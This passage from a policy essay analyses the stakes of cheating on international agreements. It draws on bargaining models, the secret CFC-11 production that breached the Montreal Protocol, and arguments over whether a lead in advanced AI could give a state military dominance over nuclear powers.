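wM′ − M > C,

where w is the weight on the future, M is what the rising state could expect from fighting now, M′ is what it could expect from fighting in the next round, and C is what war would destroy. In words, a peaceful settlement is impossible when the rising state's power grows, in a single round, by more than the whole cost of a war. In the example, 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.45 is about 0.20, which is twice the 0.10 that war would destroy.

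| Change in the rising state's chance of winning | wM′ − M | Cost of war (C) | Can a deal prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% at once | 0.198 | 0.10 | No |
| 50% to 60% | 0.036 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 60% to 70% | 0.027 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 70% to 80% | 0.018 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 50% to 80% at once, in a costlier war | 0.176 | 0.20 | Yes |

The three middle rows add up to the same shift as the first. When the shift comes in steps, the declining state can take a generous share at each stage and still have some strength left to insist on the next. From an even start, the largest jump in one round that still allows a deal is about 18 percentage points. In the last row, war destroys twice as much, and a deal becomes possible again because a ruinous war is a poor alternative even for a state that is about to lose its position. "Yes" means only that some division would satisfy both sides, who would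 still have to find it.

A state that discovers a violation of an AI agreement is in the position of the declining state, and it may attack before the cheater can use its advantage. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects follow the same reasoning but are less drastic. The prospect of attack may deter cheating, but it also makes a false alarm dangerous. But an agreement can keep the peace without changing who ends up ahead. If it spreads a shift in power over several years, it may turn the case in the first row of the table into those in the next three rows.

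### More than two rivals

All of these models have two players, and the political scientist Duncan Snidal thought that this made relative gains look more important than they are. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), he accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens quickly as more states are added.

The deal that gives one state 3 and its partner 5 shows why. If these are the only two states, the first falls behind by 2. If there is also a third state, which gets nothing, the first still loses 2 to its partner but gains 3 on the third. It ends up 0.5 ahead of the average of the other two, which is 2.5. With ten other states, nine of them outside the deal, it ends up 2.5 ahead of their average. A state that refuses every deal in which a partner gains more will fall behind all the states that accept such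 deals from one another.

In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with a further proof that his main result did not depend on the disputed assumptions. The proof may well be sound, but a country's average position relative to its rivals doesn't show whether one of them could conquer it. If only one of ten rivals could, the country's people will care about the gap with that rival, not their lead over the other nine. Having more rivals makes a country safer when they can counter a state that pulls ahead, for example by arming the weaker side or joining forces. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest, which describes advanced AI better than trade or the ozone layer.

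He also found that relative gains matter much less if the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a trust dilemma, for example, mutual restraint might be worth 5 to each side, while a state that races alone gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Under Grieco's formula, racing alone is then worth 3 + 3k, because the state values its lead of 3 as well as its payoff. That exceeds 5 only if k is above two-thirds, so a bitter enough rivalry turns the trust dilemma into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if Katzke and Futerman are right that a race for superintelligence would be bad for everyone in absolute terms, two governments sufficiently preoccupied with each other's position might therefore race anyway.

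### What to measure

Whether a rival's gain is a threat depends on four quantities that are hard to estimate: how decisive the edge is, how quickly it arrives, how much the rival would lose by using it, and how many other states could check the rival.

The decisiveness of an edge is the chance that a cheater would, after a breakout, defeat a rival that has kept to the agreed limits. To estimate it, an analyst would have to judge what the cheater could build before anyone reacted and which of the victim's defences would still work afterwards, rather than just count today's missiles or chips.

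Whether a shift in power is sudden depends on how quickly the other side can respond. A "round" in these models is the time a state needs to notice a change and respond to it. A shift that takes two years is sudden if the other side needs three years to respond, and gradual if it needs two months. Better monitoring shortens the round, so it can make the same technology less dangerous.

A state that uses its military advantage can face retaliation, lost trade and the trouble of governing a hostile population, and its leaders decide based on how severe they expect these consequences to be. The relevant number of rivals is the number of states that could catch up in time or would be willing to help the victim.

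A high value in one column can offset a high value in another. A decisive advantage may be harmless if using it would bring nuclear retaliation. Even a modest advantage may be dangerous if a rival gains it suddenly and would lose little by going to war. An illegal CFC plant scores close to zero on decisiveness, so its scores in the other three columns hardly matter.

Governments have a poor record with the first and third of these estimates. Bressler and colleagues list wars that the attackers expected to win quickly but that became years-long wars of attrition, including the invasions of Korea by Japan in 1592, Serbia by Austria-Hungary in 1914, the Soviet Union by Germany in 1941 and Iran by Iraq in 1980. Governments have often overrated attack. If leaders make the same mistake about a new technology, they will underestimate how much room they have for restraint.

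## What did cheating on the CFC phase-out gain, and what did it cost others?

The largest known secret breach of the Montreal Protocol began around 2012 and lasted about six years. The worldwide ban on making CFC-11 had taken full effect in 2010, but factories secretly made more, probably tens of thousands of tonnes a year and mostly for insulating foam. CIRES, an environmental research institute at the University of Colorado, called this the first known substantive violation of the treaty, although Russia had openly missed its deadline in the 1990s. Scientists measured both the rise in emissions and the later fall, so there are unusually good figures for how much harm the violation did and how long it took to stop.

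### How scientists found the hidden production

CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, and natural processes remove roughly 2 per cent of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Even if all production stopped, CFC-11 would still leak from old foam and cooling equipment. Scientists call the CFC-11 still held in these products the bank, and in 2008 it was about 1.4 million tonnes. As the bank runs down, the concentration in the air should fall faster.

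After 2012 it fell more slowly. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured air from remote sites around the world. The concentration dropped by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. (The number after each ± sign is one standard deviation, so the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying within the range.)

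CFC-11 emissions can be roughly estimated from the gas's concentration in the air. In 2016 the air held about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or some 5.3 million tonnes. With the average lifetime of 57.5 years that the team assumed, about 92,000 tonnes would break down in a year. The total fell by only 1 part per trillion, or about 23,000 tonnes, so about 69,000 tonnes must have entered the air. The team's fuller calculation gave 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016. That was 13,000 ± 5,000 more than the 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year in the decade to 2012, at a time when governments were reporting almost no production.

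A slower decline could also mean that the stratosphere was destroying less CFC-11, so the team looked for signs of fresh emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, as it would if northern factories were releasing more. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 now also contained more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which had not been the case before 2012. Wind simulations suggested that the simple calculation might have overstated the increase in emissions by as much as half, but no simulation with constant emissions could reproduce the measurements.

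The team concluded that somebody was making new CFC-11. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but the existing stock of the gas would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate to account for the emissions, and emissions from the United States, where many such buildings stand, had been falling.

A second group, led by Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park, worked out where much of it came from. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded spikes in CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The researchers used weather data to simulate the path of each plume, as described in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take about 3,000 tonnes, with most of the increase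 coming from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. No one has established where the rest came from, and large parts of the world have no station close enough to detect a local source.

The method detects large violations well but not small ones. The global estimate could detect an increase of 13,000 tonnes, but its uncertainty was 5,000 tonnes, so it would have missed a single plant that emitted 1,000.

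### From first emission to correction

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The worldwide ban on CFC production takes full effect |
| 2012–2013 | Emissions of CFC-11 start to rise |
| November 2017 | Montzka and colleagues submit their findings to the journal *Nature* |
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes them |
| About mid-2018 | The difference between the hemispheres starts to shrink |
| Late 2018 and 2019 | China inspects factories and announces stricter enforcement |
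| May 2019 | Rigby, Park and colleagues trace much of the rise to eastern China |
| 2019 | Global emissions return to about their 2008–2012 level |
| February 2021 | Two papers in *Nature* report the fall |

Detecting the illegal production took more than five years, and correcting it took between one and two. China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The atmospheric evidence can't show whether any official knew about the factories.

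*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) reports that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly less than before the violation. The region accounted for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall, so producers elsewhere had probably cut back too.

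Enforcement is the most likely cause of the fall in emissions. The fall came before the Covid-19 pandemic, so the pandemic's economic slump can't explain it. But the first signs of improvement appeared at about the time the discovery became public, before most of the Chinese inspections, though variations in the winds make the date uncertain. Publicity alone may have scared off some producers. Inspectors found far less illegal production than the atmospheric measurements implied, which suggests that many of the factories closed or switched chemicals without being caught.

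### What the cheaters saved

Cheating made foam cheaper to produce. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports by the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11. One factory owner told the newspaper that he chose it because it cost less than the legal alternatives.

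Production was much larger than emissions, because most of the CFC-11 in a finished foam panel stays there for years. In their 2021 paper, Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. If each tonne saved its users $1,000, an illustrative figure rather than a reported price, the total saving would have been $25 million to $100 million a year, shared among many small firms. Even the higher figure is less than 0.001 per cent of China's national income at the time. A government would gain very little by protecting this trade, and it would risk its standing in a treaty that had paid for much of the country's phase-out.

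### What everyone else lost

The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were about 4 per cent of the late-1980s peak of some 350,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year. This somewhat understates the excess, because emissions should have been falling after 2010 instead of staying level. Compared with the expected decline, the excess averaged 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2018, or 5 to 11 per cent of the peak.

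More CFCs will escape as the foam ages. The violation added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, the stock of CFCs not yet released. The range is wide because nobody knows how much the factories made. Even the top figure equals only about two years of emissions at their past peak.

Montzka and colleagues calculated that all this would add less than 60 parts per trillion to the chlorine in the atmosphere, under 2.5 per cent of the total from other gases. According to their earlier paper, total chlorine in the lower atmosphere was falling by roughly 14 parts per trillion a year before the violation. At that pace, 60 parts per trillion would take a little over four years to disappear. By this crude estimate, the violation will probably delay ozone recovery by four years or so at worst, and perhaps by a year or less if production was near the bottom of the estimated range.

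Recovery was already going to take decades. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) notes. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization.)

No government could have noticed the damage over its own territory, because the weather changes ozone levels far more from year to year than the cheating did. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026), the US oceans and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The agency still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

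### Why it was safe to find out late

Arms-control specialists use the term breakout time for the period between the start of a violation and the point where the cheater has an advantage that others can't undo. The CFC-11 producers would never have reached that point, even with another ten years of illegal production. In the earlier worked example, this means the chance q that cheating would win outright was zero, so a state could cooperate with very little trust in its partners.

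If production had continued and held emissions at their 2002–2016 average, the extra chlorine would have reached 300 parts per trillion by 2100, at least five times the amount now likely. The harm grew roughly in proportion to the delay, so finding the violation in the sixth year was worse than finding it in the third. The parties could still prevent most of the harm, but not all of it, because foam already in walls and refrigerators will leak CFCs for decades.

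No country retaliated by making CFCs again, as tit-for-tat would require. Doing so would have damaged the retaliator's own ozone and gained it only some cheap foam. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency had calculated that cutting CFCs would save the United States far more in avoided illness than it cost, even if no other country followed. Such a country does better by complying than by cheating whatever its partners do, so S is higher than P and the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Not every country was in that position. Poorer countries had less money for substitutes, and richer ones agreed to help pay for them through a fund. At their Ozone Secretariat meeting in November 2026, the parties allotted the fund $695 million for 2027–2029.

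### Russia and the smugglers

There had been earlier breaches of the treaty in the 1990s. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the January 1996 deadline. Its industry was short of money after the Soviet collapse, and its plants went on producing well over 10,000 tonnes a year. The other parties tried to confine its exports to neighbouring former Soviet states and tied financial aid to regular progress reports. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, helped Russian manufacturers switch to other chemicals, and donor governments helped pay to close the plants. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

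Russia had declared its violation, so nobody needed to search the atmosphere for evidence of it. The parties could treat the violation as a financial problem because they had no reason to fear what Russia might do with the CFCs.

Some of the Russian output reached the United States illegally. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that used CFC-12, a related chemical, and Congress had put a tax on new CFCs that reached $5.35 a pound (about $11,800 a tonne) in 1995. Smugglers could avoid this tax and undercut honest dealers. The illegal trade in the mid-1990s was estimated at 10,000 tonnes a year or more, which would have cost the US Treasury well over $100 million annually. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled, because importing used CFCs was legal, or declared that a shipment was only passing through the country.

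American customs, tax and environmental officials formed a joint task force and prosecuted importers. In 1997 the parties agreed that every member should license its imports and exports of these chemicals so that officials could compare the records at both ends of a shipment. The illegal trade shrank as the old cars wore out. The Treasury and lawful dealers had lost the most, and both could recover.

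### How trade limits and exemptions lowered the stakes

The treaty's designers reduced what a country could lose by joining. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and they also restricted trade in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Without these rules, a country that gave up CFCs might have lost business to a neighbour that had never signed. The rules instead cut that neighbour off from customers and suppliers in member countries. Staying out became more expensive as more countries joined, and every state eventually ratified.

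In the payoff table, the trade rules raised S and lowered T, at least with respect to countries outside the treaty. They did little about a hidden factory inside a member state. The parties can suspend a member's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in these chemicals as a member, but they have relied mostly on aid and diplomatic pressure.

The phase-out exempted the uses that governments would have found hardest to give up. A country could ask to keep producing a chemical that was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, if no acceptable substitute existed. The best-known exemption for CFCs was for asthma inhalers.

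Of the chemicals being phased out, halons were the most closely tied to military power. These bromine compounds put out fires in tank crew compartments, aircraft engines and warships without harming the people inside, but they also destroy ozone. Developed countries ended production at the start of 1994, but the treaty limits production rather than use, so armed forces could keep their stocks and refill them with recycled halon. In 1993 the parties judged that these supplies were sufficient and that no new production was essential for the following year. Aircraft still depend on halons, and in July 2026 the parties were discussing the continued use of halon 1301 in civil aviation, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that covers environmental negotiations.

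Governments would have found it much harder to accept a treaty that required armies to destroy their halon at once. In a war, a country that complied while its rival kept a secret stock might have lost tanks and crews that halon would have saved. That loss would still have been far from decisive, but governments would have had to judge the agreement partly as an arms treaty, with the suspicion that brings.

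The exemptions have also done damage. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other products), because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay that recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). These lawful emissions may therefore do more harm than the largest known act of cheating.

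### Ozone loss also kills

Even if this cheating delays the ozone layer's recovery by only a year or two, it will probably cause some additional deaths, although no one will ever be able to identify the victims. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts, and a molecule of CFC-11 released today may still be in the air in 2076. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

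If most countries had ignored the treaty, they would have harmed people on a scale that few arms violations could match. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without CFC controls, in which production grew by 3 per cent a year. In their model, two-thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065.

But that disaster would have required many countries to cheat for decades. Each extra tonne of CFCs does a similarly small amount of damage, and a state that complies while one partner cheats still gets nearly all the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The danger is that cheating will spread, because other states see it go unpunished or can't compete with the cheater. Governments can see this happening over several years and act before most of the damage occurs. A military betrayal of the kind Lipson described doesn't give them that time, because a single cheater can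 do the worst of the harm on its own.

The interval is useful only if somebody is measuring the air. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track ozone recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Two months later the treaty's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, or on stronger measures against illegal trade. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they also discussed another gap between what countries report and what scientists observe, this time for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers. They asked for more analysis and encouraged members to share their measurements voluntarily.

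## Could a lead in advanced AI give one state military dominance?

Unlike a secret CFC plant, a lead in advanced AI could let a state defeat its rivals, according to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, predict that states with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He also called the advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Patell and Guest attribute a similar claim about nuclear deterrence to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Bostrom had made the general case a decade earlier, when he listed hacking, technological research and economic productivity among the skills that could help a superintelligent system gain power.

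James Fearon, who devised the war constraint, disagrees. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to destroy or disable its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them, or intercept nearly all of them in flight. Cyberattacks, new weapons and better tracking might help it disable them on land or at sea, missile defence might stop those that were launched, and rapid economic growth might pay for these capabilities.

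### Cyber operations

An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by hacking the computers and radio links that leaders use to order a nuclear launch. It would have to enter systems that their owners keep off the internet, stay there unnoticed, and disable all of them at the chosen moment. Fearon points out that cyberattacks on command systems do only temporary damage, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. He thinks a worried state could protect itself by isolating its systems more strictly and giving its forces printed tables of random codes.

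In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also doubted that AI would end deterrence, but they took cyberattacks on nuclear command systems more seriously than the other threats to it. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles, but the network that connects it to the weapons may still be vulnerable to cyberattack. Some states have prepared to retaliate even if their command systems are attacked. According to the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority downwards if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. A cyberattack on such a state might set off the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

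Events in 2026 have made AI's cyber abilities much harder to dismiss. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used an AI model to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. Then, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but both are hurrying to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

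A state that alone knew of such a weakness would have a great intelligence advantage. Depending on the algorithm, it might read a rival's messages or forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that an order or software update is genuine. Old secrets would be at risk too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American military and intelligence networks, warned in a 2 December advisory that adversaries are already storing encrypted information to read later (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

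But the finding alone would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The rival's launch systems, not just its websites, would have to rely on the weak algorithms, the rival would have to keep using them, and the attacker would have to get from a broken code to control of the weapons. A random code sheet used only once has no mathematical structure for an AI to attack. The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which of these conditions hold.

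The way the news came out also matters for agreements, because both companies told the US government first. For a time, one government knew of a flaw in its rivals' defences as well as its own. Nothing public shows whether it exploited the flaw. It then urged everyone to adopt new encryption, which helped its rivals protect themselves and which a state planning to exploit the flaw would be unlikely to do. That is some evidence of restraint, but governments in Beijing or Moscow can't know whether American laboratories have found anything else that Washington has kept secret. Watching for new weapons wouldn't have warned them of this discovery either, because it came from a test on a computer.

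Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory might too. AI also helps to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an open letter describing a "defenders' window" in which to fix weaknesses that had built up over years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Fearon adds that if both sides have good cyberweapons, neither can be sure that its own forces will work, which might make both slower to attack. He allows that if only one side could find every intrusion into its own systems and disable the enemy's communications, this could greatly help a conventional offensive, at least for a while.

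### New weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a view in which advanced AI might also design weapons that nobody has thought of yet, including new weapons of mass destruction. But destructive power alone wouldn't give a state dominance over a nuclear power. A new pathogen or a vast drone swarm might kill millions of people, but nuclear weapons can already do that, and the victim could still retaliate. Fearon is more worried that AI will put such weapons within reach of terrorists and other small groups.

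He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, every defence fails by assumption. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not predict a coin toss in a private room, so a general who chose a line of attack by coin toss would keep it secret at least until the order went out. It could design a brilliant weapon, but many people would still have to build the factories, make the parts and train the troops, and they would disagree about how.

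Fearon makes one large exception, for an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or soldiers. He doesn't know what could be done about that. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller lists manipulating an enemy's political system among the powers that advocates of AI have claimed for it. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a whole population of one view, and expects AI propaganda to produce more division and distrust instead.

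His limits from physics are sound but few. No law of physics guarantees that a submarine stays hidden, so whether AI could find one is an engineering question, and the two sides have more room to disagree about it.

### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a disarming strike might work. Missile silos are in known places, so the difficult targets are mobile launchers and submarines. A large constellation of radar satellites could follow the launchers in any weather and, in some conditions, spot a moving submarine's surface wake. If the sky was clear, other satellites could use pulses of light to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres. Satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to track each one between sightings. The attacker would then fire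 fast missiles from nearby, some covering 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, to leave the victim little time to launch its own.

Pimpale also thinks more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. An attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

Fearon's main objection is that all of this would have to work at once, the first time, without a rehearsal. If an attacker destroys each of n targets with probability r, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is rⁿ, which falls as n grows.

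| Chance of destroying each target | All of 50 targets | All of 100 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

If an attack had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived. To reach that success rate, an attacker that had to find, identify, track, reach and destroy each target could fail at each step only about once in 5,000 attempts. AI might achieve such reliability in a factory, where engineers can run a process a million times and correct it. But nobody can practise on a rival's real submarines, so the leading state would not know which row of the table applied.

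Even a very effective first strike may be too risky to attempt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that if a strike destroyed 95 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the surviving 5 per cent could still do immense damage to the United States. They think most leaders would refuse that gamble.

The defender would also try to make the attack fail. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, and that decoys can make the task as hard as the defender likes. AI would help with the decoys. The Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, or that a defender could insert false images into a satellite feed. It expects hiding and finding to improve together, and any decisive lead to be brief and hard to recognise.

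A state that no longer trusted its submarines could put its nuclear weapons elsewhere. Fearon mentions lakes such as Superior and Baikal, which an enemy's hunting vessels could not reach. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that it might leave on the seabed. A desperate government could even hide nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. Ukraine has shown that a state can smuggle weapons deep into an enemy country, though it used drones rather than nuclear weapons.

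The best reply to Fearon is that these defences take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's Columbia-class submarines. Work on the first one formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier rate, and the navy would still be taking delivery of submarines designed before 2030.

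The example is alarming but one-sided, because it speeds up the search for submarines without improving the methods of hiding them. To hide them better, a navy can make decoys, change its patrols or keep more boats at sea within months, much faster than it can build a new fleet. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike against current forces more likely to succeed, and that the scramble to restore deterrence could be dangerous. His case is therefore stronger against a permanent escape from retaliation than against a temporary one, which makes the pace of AI progress important.

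### Stopping the missiles that survive

If a first strike destroyed most of an arsenal, a missile defence would only have to stop the remaining missiles. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States considered this idea in the 1980s, gave it up because of the cost, and is now pursuing it again as Golden Dome.

A first strike combined with missile defence is a more plausible route to dominance than either alone. Suppose 100 launchers carry one warhead each, a first strike destroys each launcher with 99 per cent probability, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the remaining warheads. The defence raises the chance that no warhead gets through from 37 to 90 per cent. But if one submarine escaped with 100 warheads, a defence that stopped each with 99 per cent probability would have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all. Interceptors in orbit could hit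 the missiles before they released their warheads. If they stopped each of perhaps 20 missiles with the same 99 per cent probability, the chance of stopping them all would be 82 per cent, and the attacker would still be risking several cities on a system that had never faced a real attack.

The cost of interceptors has also been an obstacle in the past. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can bankrupt the side trying to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. But Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut for the mid-2030s, which would make the two prices equal. A much richer state might still win at equal prices, unless its rival used decoys that cost far less than either missiles or interceptors.

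Fearon expects the rival to do that and also to build missiles that change course unpredictably in flight. If those failed, the rival could send its bombs by sea or smuggle them in as drug traffickers do, so even a perfect missile shield would not provide complete protection.

### Economic and industrial scale

A lead in AI could also bring dominance more slowly, through economic growth. If AI could do most human work, the leading state's economy might grow so quickly that it could outbuild everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this as the usual reasoning behind a race to AGI, but question how quickly a state could use a lead in software to produce weapons. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most useful weapons, such as drones. Progress has been slower in robotics than in software, so a state with the best AI might not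 be able to make drones fast enough to overwhelm a rival.

Pimpale replies that much of the cost of military hardware is office work. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 or 22 per cent. Production took the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. To reach the tenfold saving, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks that bought-in parts could become much cheaper, because a device that helps a satellite stay oriented can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. This is possible, but suppliers, testing and factories would have to change too. Part of the research budget also goes on fuel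 and hardware that AI can't make free.

Even a huge economy may not give a state military dominance. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended heavily on the size of its army and the economy behind it. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy by comparison, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It has also kept building them despite America's much larger arsenal. Economic growth won't make a nuclear power easy to conquer unless it also pays for a way to escape retaliation.

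### How far ahead a state would have to be

Many arguments for racing assume that the first state to reach some level of AI will dominate every state below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of the gap matters more. In their example, a state with level 30 AI might dominate one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also argues that the United States would not automatically gain supremacy by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

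A state that has fallen behind can also narrow the gap by stealing the leading model, which is easier than developing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies will soon be able to keep out a determined government. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a rival might attack the leader's project before the lead became decisive.

A state gains a decisive advantage from AI only if it stays in control of the system. AI may improve itself so quickly that rivals have no time to respond, but very fast, careless development also makes losing control more likely. The government that wins the race might therefore have nothing it can safely use as a weapon.

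Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of these points is conclusive. AI may improve security as well as aid theft, and a rival may hesitate to attack a data centre for fear of starting a war. Their objections make it less likely that being first is enough, while Fearon's apply even if one state has a very large lead. Someone who accepts both sets of objections should think a decisive advantage over a nuclear power is unlikely, but should not rule it out.

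### Conquest, coercion and states without nuclear weapons

A state without nuclear weapons is much less able to resist domination. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to create similar opportunities for the armies that first use it well. He guesses that AI will on the whole favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. That advantage would do little to protect a small country whose rival had a large lead in AI and could shut down the country's communications before invading.

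A state leading in AI might still get its way in a dispute with a nuclear power without attempting conquest. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the one with the better army. A government fighting for its survival would accept a very high risk, so even a large lead in AI would do little to help a rival force it from office. It might accept much less risk over a remote island or a partner's territory.

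An imperfect first-strike capability could matter in smaller disputes. If AI reduced the number of cities a leader expected to lose in retaliation from a hundred to two, invading the rival would still be madness, but the leader might take more risks over something smaller. Pimpale goes further and argues that a state able to disarm its rivals would have enormous bargaining power even if it never fired a missile. A smaller advantage could matter in a conflict over Taiwan. Fearon suggests that China could use better AI targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, although the United States could make those forces harder to hit by moving and hiding them.

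Some states would lose far more than others if another party cheated on an AI agreement. The United States or China would probably keep its independence if the other cheated, but might lose influence in regions it cares about. A country without nuclear weapons could lose its independence, and its own compliance would do little to prevent that, since few such countries could build the most advanced systems anyway. Japan and South Korea rely on an American promise to defend them, so they would have to consider whether Washington would still risk nuclear war for them against an opponent with much better AI.

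## How fast could an AI lead grow, and how long would it last?

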